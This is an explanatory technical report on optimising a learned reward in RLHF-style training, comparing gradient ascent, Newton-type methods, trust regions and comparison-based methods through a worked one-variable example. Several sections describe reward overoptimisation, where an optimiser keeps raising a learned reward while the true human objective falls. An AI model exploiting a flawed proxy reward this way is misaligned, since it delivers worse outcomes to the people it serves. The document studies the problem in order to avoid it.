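# Optimising a learned reward with few human answers and limited steps: gradient ascent, Newton-type methods and Bayesian optimisation compared

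## What is being optimised, and what is scarce

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for pursuing a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge examples of a system's behaviour, a computer fits a function that predicts their judgements, and engineers adjust the system to score higher on that function. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns by trial and error, using rewards from a model of human preferences. Developers use it to train large language models, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists image generation, games and robotics as applications. The survey traces the method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an objective from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of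 from numerical rewards.

Hand-written rewards, the older alternative, fail in familiar ways. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. A reward learned from people is often closer to what they want, but it is still an approximation built from a limited number of answers. A system that optimises it hard enough tends to end up where the approximation overestimates how good the outcome is. Whoever runs the system therefore has to decide at every step how far to rely on the learned reward and when to ask people for more answers.

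### The loop of asking, fitting and moving

The *true objective*, J, is what people would want on full and correct reflection. Nobody observes it directly, so engineers fit a function to human judgements to predict it. This function is the *learned reward*, r̂. Optimisation changes either a design or a policy. A design is a set of adjustable numbers, such as the settings of a walking robot. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually with some randomness. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

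Kaufmann and colleagues describe a generic loop that connects these pieces. It starts with an untrained policy and a store of randomly generated behaviour. In each round, a person answers questions about examples drawn from the store, and the program adds the answers to the data and refits r̂. It then runs the current policy to generate new behaviour and updates the policy to score better on the new r̂. The person need not be present throughout, and the policy can keep training while answers are outstanding. Because r̂ is refitted as new answers arrive, the policy is climbing a function that keeps changing.

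Some projects go round the loop only once. Feedback is *online* if people give new answers as the system changes, and *offline* if they give all their answers beforehand. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) describes how language-model developers often collect comparisons before training starts, using replies that other models wrote. The model in training then gets no feedback on its own replies, which become less like the ones people judged.

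The literature also uses "online" in a weaker sense. At NeurIPS 2024, Bagnell, Sun and co-authors compared "online" reinforcement learning with "offline" methods, which adjust the policy directly from human preference comparisons. Both started from the same fixed set of comparisons. The online methods generate new replies, but a learned reward scores them and no person sees them. In this report, "online" always means collecting new human answers.

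### Two things called a query

Evaluating r̂ and asking a person are both called queries, but they are very different. Evaluating r̂ is a computation. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for text, engineers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. A computer can produce millions of these scores. Where the design is a set of continuous numbers, it can also calculate the exact derivatives of r̂, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each number. With text, the derivatives take more work because engineers have to estimate them from sampled replies, but the sampling also takes only computing time.

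The scarce resource is the *human query*, one question to a person, usually which of two options is better. Answers take time and money, may come late, and may differ between people. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these problems may explain why so many studies test new algorithms on simulated feedback. Comparisons are popular because people find them easier to give than ratings, and because ratings depend on the baseline the rater has in mind. But a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information. *Online Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2020 Caltech dissertation, points out that people can answer only a limited number of questions, and that the kind they answer most reliably is less informative than an absolute measurement.

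Evaluating r̂ cannot replace asking people, because even a million evaluations add no information about J. Likewise, an exact derivative of r̂ is not necessarily an accurate derivative of J. Moves can also be scarce, when each one requires a long training run, a physical trial or a public release. A shortage of moves favours different methods from a shortage of human answers.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

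The usual way to get from answers to r̂ is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It remains an active subject: Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, survey its theory for very large numbers of options and comparisons, along with its use in aligning AI systems with preferences. The model gives every option a value and ties the chance of each answer to the difference between two values:

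P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(J(A) − J(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two options of equal value each win half the time. An option whose value is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one higher by 3 wins about 95%. The model allows for mistakes but assumes that they are random and become rarer as the gap widens. A person with a consistent bias would violate this assumption. Lambert points out that only differences in value affect the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every value leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of r̂, which engineers set by convention.

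Fitting r̂ means putting r̂ in the place of J in that formula and choosing the version under which the recorded answers are most probable. This is the method of maximum likelihood. In practice a computer minimises a sum with one term for each answer,

loss = −log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)),

which is small where r̂ already ranked the winner well above the loser and large where it had them the wrong way round. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the mechanics. Each answer pushes the scores by the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. Suppose r̂ gave an option a 90% chance. A win moves its score up by an amount proportional to 0.1, and a loss moves it down by an amount proportional to 0.9.

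Maximum likelihood returns a single best-fitting function without estimating its uncertainty at any point. The loss measures how well r̂ predicts choices between pairs that people have already compared, but the optimiser uses r̂ to look for a maximum, possibly among options that no one has seen. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch can lead to poor policies even when the fit is good.

### Steps, gradients and curvature

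The *step size* is how far the design or policy moves in one update. For a design it is a distance between two settings. For a policy the numbers inside the model are a poor guide, since a small change to them can alter behaviour a great deal, and engineers prefer to compare the outputs. The standard measure is the *KL divergence* between the new policy π and a reference policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

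The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they behave identically, and it grows as the new one favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose centres are a distance d apart, it is d²/2, so making the distance ten times as large makes the divergence a hundred times as large. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL term that holds the policy near a reference is still the most popular control in RLHF as of 2026. Practitioners speak of "KL distance", but swapping the two policies generally gives a different number, so it is not a true distance.

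Step size need not match *probe distance*, which is how far the options shown to a person are from the current point. An engineer can ask people about a distant option and then take a small step, or ask about nearby options and then take a large step based on the answers.

The *gradient* g gives the direction and rate of steepest increase at a point. It is the list of slopes with respect to each adjustable number, and it predicts the effect of a short step s:

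r̂(x + s) ≈ r̂(x) + g·s.

*Curvature* describes how the gradient itself changes as one moves. With several variables it takes the form of a table of second derivatives, the Hessian matrix H, and including it gives a better prediction over a longer step:

r̂(x + s) ≈ r̂(x) + g·s + ½ s·Hs.

The first formula treats the slope of r̂ as constant. The second can account for the slope levelling off, so it can estimate where the maximum is. Both describe r̂ near x, and neither guarantees anything about J.

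### A running example

A problem with one variable is enough to show the difficulty. Let a design have a single setting x, which can take any value from 0 to 10 and starts at 0. The true objective is

J(x) = x − x²/4,

which is best at x = 2, where J = 1. The engineers do not know this. They have asked people about settings between 0 and 1 and fitted the learned reward

r̂(x) = x − x²/20.

By convention both functions are 0 at x = 0, so the error of r̂ is x²/5, which is at most 0.2 in the region the data came from.

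| Setting x | True objective J | Learned reward r̂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | −15 | 5 | 20 |

The learned reward r̂ is highest at x = 10, the worst setting available. From x = 2 onwards, r̂ keeps rising while the true objective J falls. Continuing to increase r̂ after J starts to fall is called *overoptimisation*. In language models, it can appear as repeated text or sudden switches of language.

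At the starting point, r̂ matches J in value and in gradient, which is 1 for both. Its only error is in the curvature, which is −0.1 instead of −0.5. Even a careful fit could have this error, because comparisons near the starting point barely reveal it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 68% of people asked to choose between x = 0 and x = 1 would pick x = 1, while r̂ predicts 72%. It would take about 500 answers to that question to distinguish the gap clearly from chance. A question comparing x = 2 with x = 10 would reveal the error almost immediately, because r̂ gives x = 10 a 96% chance of being chosen, while people whose answers follow J would practically never choose it. But the engineers would have to think of asking that question, which is far outside the region they have been asking about.

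The example is easier than most real problems in some respects. With a learned reward that has millions of parameters, the gradient may be wrong too, even at the start, and nobody can plot the reward beside J.

### Three ways to choose the next move

*Gradient ascent* takes a small step in the direction where r̂ rises fastest, then recalculates the gradient at the new point. *Newton-type methods* divide the gradient by the curvature to estimate where the top lies and step towards it, usually within a *trust region*, the area around the current point in which they rely on their model of r̂. *Bayesian optimisation* keeps a probability distribution over the functions that could have produced the answers so far, and picks its next trial using an *acquisition function*, which scores each candidate on its expected value and the uncertainty of that value. Stanford's *Model-Free Preference Optimization*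 describes a version for comparisons, whose explicit aim is to find the best option with as few questions as possible.

All three methods can work from the same human answers, and all three would reach the top if r̂ were accurate and had one smooth peak. They differ in how they handle the possibility that r̂ is wrong. A long step helps only if r̂ is still accurate where the step ends, which depends largely on how quickly r̂ loses accuracy away from its data. Short steps are safer but may require more rounds of questions, though the number of answers a method uses is separate from the number of steps it takes. Exploring can also mean trying poor settings. In the example, a trial at x = 1 falls 0.25 short of the best setting, and a trial at x = 10 falls 16 short. The sum of these losses over all trials is the *regret*. A method that learns quickly from a few terrible trials may suit a simulator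 but be unacceptable for a medical device. If people's answers do not follow J at all because the judges share a mistake, more questions of the same kind make r̂ a better model of that mistake, and the methods differ in how far they move x on the basis of it.

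## The case for small gradient steps

In gradient ascent, a short step will improve J if the learned reward r̂ has roughly the right slope at the current point, even if r̂ is badly wrong about where the best design lies and how good it is. After the step, engineers can ask people about the new point, correct the slope and move again.

### How long a step can be

Let g be the true gradient of J at the current point x, and let ĝ be the engineers' estimate of it. The argument has two premises:

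1. J is smooth, with curvature at most L. The slope of J changes by at most L for each unit of distance.
2. The estimate errs by at most ε, so |ĝ − g| ≤ ε.

The first premise limits how quickly an uphill slope can turn into a downhill one. For a move of length s in a direction u, where u has length 1,

J(x + su) ≥ J(x) + s(g·u) − ½Ls².

Now let u point along ĝ. The slope of J in that direction is g·u. It can fall short of |ĝ| by at most the error in the estimate, so it is at least |ĝ| − ε. Substituting this gives

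J(x + su) − J(x) ≥ s(|ĝ| − ε) − ½Ls².

If ε is smaller than |ĝ|, the right-hand side is positive for every s between 0 and 2(|ĝ| − ε)/L, so any step in that range improves J. The guaranteed gain is largest at s = (|ĝ| − ε)/L, where it equals (|ĝ| − ε)²/(2L).

In the running example, J(x) = x − x²/4 has a slope of 1 at the start and a curvature of 0.5 everywhere. With ĝ = 1, ε = 0 and L = 0.5, every step shorter than 4 improves J. This limit is exact, because J(4) = J(0) = 0. A step of half the limit reaches the maximum at x = 2. If the engineers know only that their slope estimate is within 0.2 of the true slope, the limit drops to 3.2. A step of 1.6 then gives the largest guaranteed gain, 0.64. The actual gain would be 0.96, because the estimate happens to be exact.

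The derivation depends on r̂ only near x, so the error of 20 at x = 10 does not affect the first step. The gradient estimate ĝ can also be crude. With several variables, a short enough step along ĝ improves J whenever ĝ lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient, and an estimate 60 degrees off still improves J half as fast as a perfect one.

### Where the premises fail

Smoothness is an assumption about what people want, and sometimes their preferences change abruptly. Suppose a part breaks when x goes above 1.2, so that J drops by 3 there. At x = 1.1 the slope is still positive, and the values of J nearby show no sign of the drop. A step of 0.2 then loses about 2.9, although the formula predicted a gain. Shorter steps would not have prevented the drop, but they would have left the design just past 1.2. If the engineers can still go back, it helps to ask people to compare the last two settings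 at that point, because only about 5% would prefer the new one and the problem would show up immediately.

Mathematicians can relax this premise somewhat. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) allows an objective with kinks, where no gradient exists. Its method averages the objective over a small ball around each point, which rounds off the kinks, and searches for a point where the nearby gradients roughly cancel out. The method needs more comparisons than it would need numerical scores, by a factor that grows with the number of variables. It still requires a limit on how fast the objective can change, which rules out a sudden drop like the one at 1.2.

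The second premise is harder to check, because differentiating r̂ gives no value for ε, and only new answers from people can show how ε has changed. In the example, the slope of r̂ is 1 − x/10 and the slope of J is 1 − x/2, so the error is 0.4x. It is zero at the start, 0.2 at x = 0.5 and 0.8 at x = 2. At x = 2 the slope of r̂ is also 0.8, so the longest permitted step is zero, and an engineer who knew ε would stop exactly at the maximum of J. An engineer who measured an error of 0.2 at x = 0.5 and assumed it held everywhere would continue to x = 8, where J is −8.

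Past x = 2 the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a step along the slope of r̂ doesn't help, however short it is. From x = 3, a step of 0.1 lowers the true reward by about 0.05, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.75. The shorter step does less damage, but the next one goes in the same direction and adds to the loss.

### Small steps on a fixed reward

It is tempting to conclude that small steps are safe in themselves. The running example shows otherwise. Suppose the engineers never ask another question and repeat the update

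x ← x + η(1 − x/10),

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of each step.

| Learning rate η | Steps until J is near its peak | Steps until J is below its starting value | Where x ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 223 | 511 | 10 |

All three runs follow nearly the same path to the worst available setting. With a learning rate ten times smaller, a run takes ten times as many steps to get there.

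Language-model training follows the same pattern. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of the models. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score rose on both reward models. After that, it kept rising only on the model used for training.

Collecting new answers during the ascent changes where it ends. When x reaches 2, the engineers can ask people to choose between 1.5 and 2.5. r̂ predicts that 69% will pick 2.5, but people split evenly. At x = 3, r̂ predicts that 67% will prefer 3.5 to 2.5, but only 38% do. Engineers who refit r̂ to these answers, or who stop once people no longer prefer the newer setting, finish close to x = 2. Small steps give them more opportunities to ask before much harm is done. If they do not ask, their only other protection is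 to stop early, and they cannot use r̂ to decide when.

### Gradients from the learned reward

For a design made of continuous numbers, ĝ is simply the derivative of r̂. A language model produces words, and there is no such thing as a slightly different word. The probability of each reply does vary smoothly with the numbers inside the model, though, so engineers differentiate that instead. The *policy gradient* is

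gradient of the average reward = the average, over replies y drawn from π, of r̂(y) × gradient of log π(y).

To estimate it, the program samples several replies to a prompt, scores them with r̂ and subtracts a baseline such as the average score. It then adjusts the model to make the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely. Engineers tend to use small learning rates and only a few passes through the prompts, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

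The error ε in a policy gradient has two parts. The first comes from estimating an average from a limited number of samples, and shrinks with more computing. The second is the difference between the slope of r̂ and the slope of J, which more sampling does not reduce.

### Gradients from comparisons alone

It is possible to skip r̂ and estimate the gradient of J from people's choices. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, developed a method of this kind for search engines. A user's clicks do not reveal how good a page of results is. But if the engine mixes the results of two ranking rules into one list, the clicks indicate which rule the user prefers. Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, repeats five steps:

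1. Take the current setting, w.
2. Draw a random direction, u, of length 1.
3. Create a rival setting, w + δu, moving it back inside the permitted region if necessary.
4. Compare w with the rival once.
5. If the rival wins, move to w + γu. If it loses, stay at w.

Here δ is the probe distance and γ is the step size. Uphill rivals win more often than downhill ones, so the moves drift uphill on average, even though each direction is random and each answer may be wrong.

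At x = 1 in the running example, with a probe distance of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the uphill rival at 1.5 wins 55% of its comparisons and the downhill rival at 0.5 wins 42%. Each direction is tried half the time, so after one answer x has a 27% chance of moving up and a 21% chance of moving down, and otherwise stays put. On average, x rises by only 0.006 per answer. At x = 2, the true optimum, the two rivals are equally likely to win, so the average movement is zero. There x fluctuates around the optimum with no tendency to continue towards x = 10, because there is no fixed r̂ to exploit.

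Yue and Joachims proved that the average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero if J has a single smooth peak. They also simulated users of a web search engine whose ranking rule had 367 adjustable numbers. The best final ranking quality, 0.595 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from a probe distance of 1 and a step size of 0.01, a hundredth of the probe distance. At the same probe distance, quality was lower with both a shorter step of 0.001 (0.568) and a longer step of 0.1 (0.570). The simulated users chose according to relevance labels already in the dataset, so the test is weak evidence of how well real clicks would have worked.

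Probes need to be longer than steps because people find it hard to choose between options that are nearly the same. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) builds this difficulty into its model of the judge, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. It compares the task to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking whether the new lens is better or worse. It also proves that methods limited to noisy scores or comparisons of this kind cannot improve as quickly as methods with access to noisy gradients. Giving up r̂ is therefore a real disadvantage, because every piece of the gradient then comes from a human answer.

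A judge who ranks several options provides more information at a time. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) generate a handful of random variations, or probes, around the current point, have a person rank them and average the differences between the better and worse ones. "Zeroth-order" means the method never uses a derivative. Their proof contains a version of the step-size bound above, with ε replaced by the probe distance multiplied by the curvature. Engineers can therefore reduce the error by bringing the probes closer, at least until people can no longer tell the options apart. This is a considerable advantage over relying on r̂, whose error they cannot see. The proof assumes that the rankings are correct, though the method also coped with some mistakes in simulations.

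Tang and colleagues also use the judge to choose the step length, so no one has to know L or ε to set it. After finding a direction, they show the judge several points along it, including the current one. They move to the point the judge likes best, or stay where they are if that is the current point. In the running example, if the options were x = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, an accurate judge would choose 2.

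The researchers tried the method on an image generator, adjusting the random noise from which it produces a picture. With people ranking the results, the pictures gained detail and hands looked more realistic. Some pictures came out worse than the originals when the same algorithm used an automatic score for how well a picture matches its caption. This would be expected from optimising a fixed proxy, but the evidence is thin because the researchers did the ranking themselves and presented selected examples.

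### Noise and the newer comparison methods

If judgements are noisy, shortening the probes eventually makes the estimate worse. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, analysed a method that compares the current point with one random neighbour and always moves, towards the neighbour if it wins and away from it if it loses. The inequality behind their main result contains the terms

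Lδ + 4σ_f/δ,

where σ_f measures the noise in the evaluations. A long probe makes the first term large, because the slope changes along the way. A short one makes the second term large, because noise swamps the difference between the options. The sum is smallest when δ = 2√(σ_f/L), and even then it is not zero. Taking more steps does not remove it either, so with one noisy comparison per step the analysis guarantees only that the method gets into the neighbourhood of a flat point. Asking several people the same question would reduce the noise, at the price of more answers.

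To optimise a policy, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, make a small random change to its parameters, run the original and altered versions, and have people compare their behaviour. The share of people who prefer the altered version gives an estimate of the difference in value, and so of the slope in that direction. Their bound on the remaining error includes a term that grows with d²/√M, where d is the number of parameters and M is the number of people who judge each pair, so keeping that term constant requires M to grow roughly as the fourth power of d. The bound may be pessimistic, but a method that needed this many people would be unworkable for a model with billions of parameters.

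*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies comparisons to language models, using a stored answer in place of the person. The program makes a small random change to the model and checks whether the change makes the reply that people preferred more likely and the rejected reply less likely. Each check gives one bit, the sign of the slope in that direction, and the program combines many of these bits into an update. The researchers use the method on pairs whose two replies have about the same probability under the model. On such pairs, standard training can widen the gap between the two replies while making both less likely, shifting probability to a third reply that nobody wanted.

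The method improved benchmark scores for models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. An "online" version samples new replies to measure the KL divergence and shortens the step if the divergence is too large. But people do not judge those replies, so the method cannot detect when J starts to fall.

### Local optima

Gradient ascent stops wherever the slope is zero, which may not be the highest point. Suppose the true objective in the example had a second, taller peak at x = 8. Starting from 0, the method would still settle at x = 2. New questions near x = 2 would not reveal the taller peak, because people comparing 1.5 with 2.5 would correctly report that neither is better.

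Yue and Joachims guaranteed convergence to the best setting by assuming that the reward has a single peak. Tang and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for human preferences, so they drop it and prove only that their method reaches a point where the slope is close to zero. Zhang and Ying's guarantee for policies has the same limitation.

Longer probes can help with small bumps. Dueling bandit gradient descent climbs a version of the objective averaged over the probe distance, which smooths out peaks much narrower than that distance but leaves a broad second peak several units away. Engineers can restart from different points, but each time they have to decide where to start and collect a new set of answers. If J probably has several broad peaks, this is a serious reason to prefer a method that deliberately tries distant settings.

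### Flat landscapes

Gradient ascent can also stall when the policy could still improve a lot. A policy gradient depends on differences in reward between the replies the policy produces. If r̂ gives them all nearly the same score, the gradient is nearly zero.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between two replies. It gives the better one with probability p, and r̂ scores that reply higher by Δ. If one model parameter equals the log-odds of the better reply, the gradient of the average reward with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p)Δ. With p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.02, the gradient is only 0.005 because the scores are close. With p = 0.001 and Δ = 2, it is even smaller, about 0.002, because the policy hardly ever produces the better reply, even though the reward clearly separates the two.

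Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of r̂ over replies drawn from the current policy. They proved that when the variance is low, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both the true reward and the learned one. The gradient does not recover quickly during training, because the higher derivatives are small too.

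A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. A model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still be very slow to learn from. Razin and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, all normalised to the same scale, and used a separate, high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. They made one of the training rewards by squeezing the stand-in's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111. The ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own replies. The true reward improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

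Over the first pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in the true reward, while accuracy on replies from other models correlated at −0.51. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance, so the exact values mean little. The negative correlation in particular may not hold for another set of models. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the improvement than either alone, at 0.94.

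In the first couple of passes, some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward directly. They lost that advantage with longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. A steep r̂ makes the policy move quickly even when it is not moving towards J.

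Low variance also weakens the guarantee behind small steps. The longest safe step is 2(|ĝ| − ε)/L, so when |ĝ| is close to zero, even a small error can make the direction unreliable. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not help, because it also multiplies their errors by ten. Engineers can look for a reward model that gives clearly different scores to the replies their own policy produces. Razin and colleagues found that the best choice differed from one language model to another, so a general ranking of reward models cannot identify the best one for each policy. In theory, natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to suit the local shape of the problem, would also speed up the policy's progress. It requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and for the model in Razin and colleagues' main experiment that matrix would have nearly 8 billion billion entries.

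## The case for using curvature: Newton-type methods

A gradient shows which direction to step in but doesn't determine how far to go. In gradient ascent, engineers have to choose the step length from bounds on the slope's error and on the curvature, and they rarely know those bounds. Newton-type methods use the curvature to calculate the length. For example, if the slope is 1 and falls by 0.5 for each unit travelled, it reaches zero after 2 units, so the top should be 2 units away. Newton-type methods make this calculation for all the variables at once, and they are most attractive when only a few steps are possible.

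### The Newton step

The method starts from the quadratic approximation of r̂ around the current point, r̂(x) + g·s + ½ s·Hs. Its slope with respect to s is g + Hs. At a peak the slope is zero, which gives

s = −H⁻¹g.

With one variable, the step is the slope divided by the size of the curvature. If r̂ is exactly quadratic and has a peak, a single step reaches it. Otherwise the program recalculates g and H at the new point and repeats.

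Dividing by the curvature also corrects for badly scaled variables. Suppose a design has two settings, both best at 1, and the reward has a curvature of −1 in the first and −100 in the second. From (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 100). If the learning rate is above 0.02, gradient ascent overshoots further with each step in the second setting. At a rate of 0.01, it reaches the best value of the second setting in one step but takes 459 steps to bring the first within 1% of its best value. Newton's method divides each part of the gradient by the size of the curvature in that setting, which gives a step of (1, 1) and reaches the best design in one step. Measuring the second setting in different units would change the path of gradient ascent but not the Newton step. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a study of how to shrink language models, gives this property, called affine invariance, as the reason second-order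 methods can converge in far fewer iterations.

The advantage grows close to a peak. *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance* (Nesterov and Polyak, 2006) proved that a scaled measure of the remaining gradient shrinks to at most 8/3 of its own square at each step. A value of 0.01 falls below 0.0003 after one step and below 0.0000002 after two. Theory now also supports using curvature from the start, although engineers have often used gradient steps at first and Newton steps only near the end. *Minimizing Uniformly Convex Functions by Cubic Regularization of Newton Method* (Doikov and Nesterov, 2019) proved that, on functions whose curvature stays between two fixed limits and never changes sign, a Newton method needs fewer iterations than the gradient method in the worst case, even from far away. These results concern the number of steps and assume exact derivatives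 of the function that matters, which here is J.

### Dividing by an unreliable number

In the running example, r̂ has the correct slope of 1 at x = 0, but its curvature is −0.1 instead of the true −0.5. The Newton step is therefore 1/0.1 = 10, which lands exactly on the maximum of r̂, where J is −15. With the true curvature, the step would be 1/0.5 = 2, which reaches the true optimum.

| Size of curvature used | Step from x = 0 | J after the step |
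|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 (true value) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 (value in r̂) | 10 | −15 |

Underestimating the curvature does more damage than overestimating it. Using twice the true curvature loses a quarter of the possible gain, and using half the true curvature loses all of it. Below half, the step makes the design worse than at the start, and the loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. Gradient ascent on a fixed r̂ also ends at x = 10, but it passes through or near x = 2 on the way, where the engineers could have asked people a question.

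Curvature is also the least reliable thing that a learned reward provides. One way to see this is to estimate it from values at three points a distance δ apart:

curvature ≈ (right value − 2 × middle value + left value) / δ².

If each value may be wrong by e, the slope at the middle point may be wrong by e/δ and the curvature by 4e/δ². With e = 0.02 and the points 0, 0.5 and 1, where the engineers have data, the slope at 0.5 may be wrong by 0.04, about 5% of its true value, and the curvature by 0.32, or 64%. In the worst case, the slope is exactly right but the curvature comes out at −0.18, and the Newton step goes from 0.5 to about 4.7, where J is −0.8. Errors of 0.02 would hardly affect the answers r̂ predicts within the data, because they change the predicted share of people choosing an option by at most about one percentage point.

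Newton-type methods also depend on the form of r̂. If r̂ is a piecewise linear neural network, its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, whatever the curvature of J. A Newton step divides by the second derivative, so it is undefined there, even if the network ranks options well.

### How much there is to estimate

If the engineers see only values, they must fit every coefficient of a quadratic model from those values. With d variables, the model has one constant, d slopes and d(d + 1)/2 distinct curvatures, because each pair of variables can interact. That makes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, compared with d + 1 for a linear model.

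| Variables | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 |

Comparisons do not determine the constant term, so there is one fewer coefficient to find, but each answer gives at most one bit. Assuming that the variables do not interact would reduce the 5,151 coefficients to 201, but this assumption about J may be false.

A computer can calculate the Hessian of r̂ without any more human answers. But where the existing answers don't determine the curvature of r̂, it comes from the choice of model.

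### Wrong signs and saddle points

The Newton step goes to the point where the quadratic model is flat, which need not be a peak. If r̂ in the running example had a curvature of +0.1 at the start, the formula would give a step of −10, away from the optimum. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, gives this as one of the method's two weaknesses far from a solution, the other being that it can diverge.

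With several variables, the model can curve down in one direction and up in another. A flat point with this mixed shape is a *saddle point*. Take the reward −a² + b² at a = 1, b = 0.1. The gradient is (−2, 0.2), so a small gradient step would raise b, and the reward would keep rising as b grows. The Newton step is (−1, −0.1), which lands on the saddle at (0, 0). The reward rises from −0.99 to 0, but the method stops because the gradient at the saddle is zero.

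### Damping

The simplest repair is to add a positive number γ to the size of the curvature in every direction:

s = (γI − H)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix. A large enough γ outweighs any upward curvature, so the step always goes uphill on r̂. As γ grows, the step shrinks towards g/γ, an ordinary gradient step. Nesterov and Polyak credit this idea to Levenberg and Marquardt, and note that some see it as a mixture of the two methods.

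In the running example, γ = 0.4 gives a step of 1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 2. That works because r̂ happens to understate the curvature by 0.4, but the engineers do not know this amount. *Regularized Newton Method with Global O(1/k²) Convergence* (2021) proves that setting γ from the size of the gradient makes Newton's method converge from any starting point on convex problems (for a reward, those that never curve upwards). But the method converges to the maximum of the function it is given, so on r̂ it would still end at x = 10.

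### Trust regions

A trust region limits the length of the step directly and adjusts the limit according to how well the model has predicted. One common version works as follows:

1. Find the best point of the quadratic model within a distance Δ of the current point.
2. Measure the actual gain at that point and divide it by the predicted gain.
3. If the ratio is positive, move there. Otherwise stay.
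4. If the ratio is above 0.75, double Δ. If it is below 0.25, halve Δ.

Everything depends on who measures the actual gain. Suppose people measure it accurately, and Δ starts at 1.

| Trial | Predicted gain | Gain in J | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 | Move, double Δ to 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | Stay, halve Δ to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Move, keep Δ at 1 |
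| 2 to 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.33 | Stay, halve Δ to 0.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.39 | −0.06 | −0.16 | Stay, halve Δ to 0.25 |

The design stays at the true optimum from then on, even though nobody has corrected r̂. If a program measures the "actual" gain with r̂ instead, the test checks only whether the quadratic matches r̂. The match is always exact because r̂ is itself quadratic, so the ratio is 1 every time, Δ doubles after each move, and the design goes from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and 10.

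People cannot report a gain in J as a number, but under the Bradley–Terry model it can be calculated as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the new setting. Measuring a gain to within 0.2 takes roughly 400 answers, so the five trials in the table would take about 2,000. Testing only whether people prefer the new setting, as some local forms of Bayesian optimisation do, takes fewer answers. A single answer is still weak evidence, because 44% of people would choose x = 3 over x = 2 even though J is lower there.

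### Cubic regularisation

Nesterov and Polyak replaced the hard boundary with a penalty that grows with the cube of the distance. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most M for each unit of distance. The quadratic approximation is then wrong by at most M|s|³/6 after a step of length |s|. For a reward, the method chooses the s that maximises

g·s + ½ s·Hs − (M/6)|s|³.

This expression never exceeds the actual gain, so any step that makes it positive increases the function's value. Such a step exists even at a saddle point, where g is zero, because a small move in an upward-curving direction makes the expression positive.

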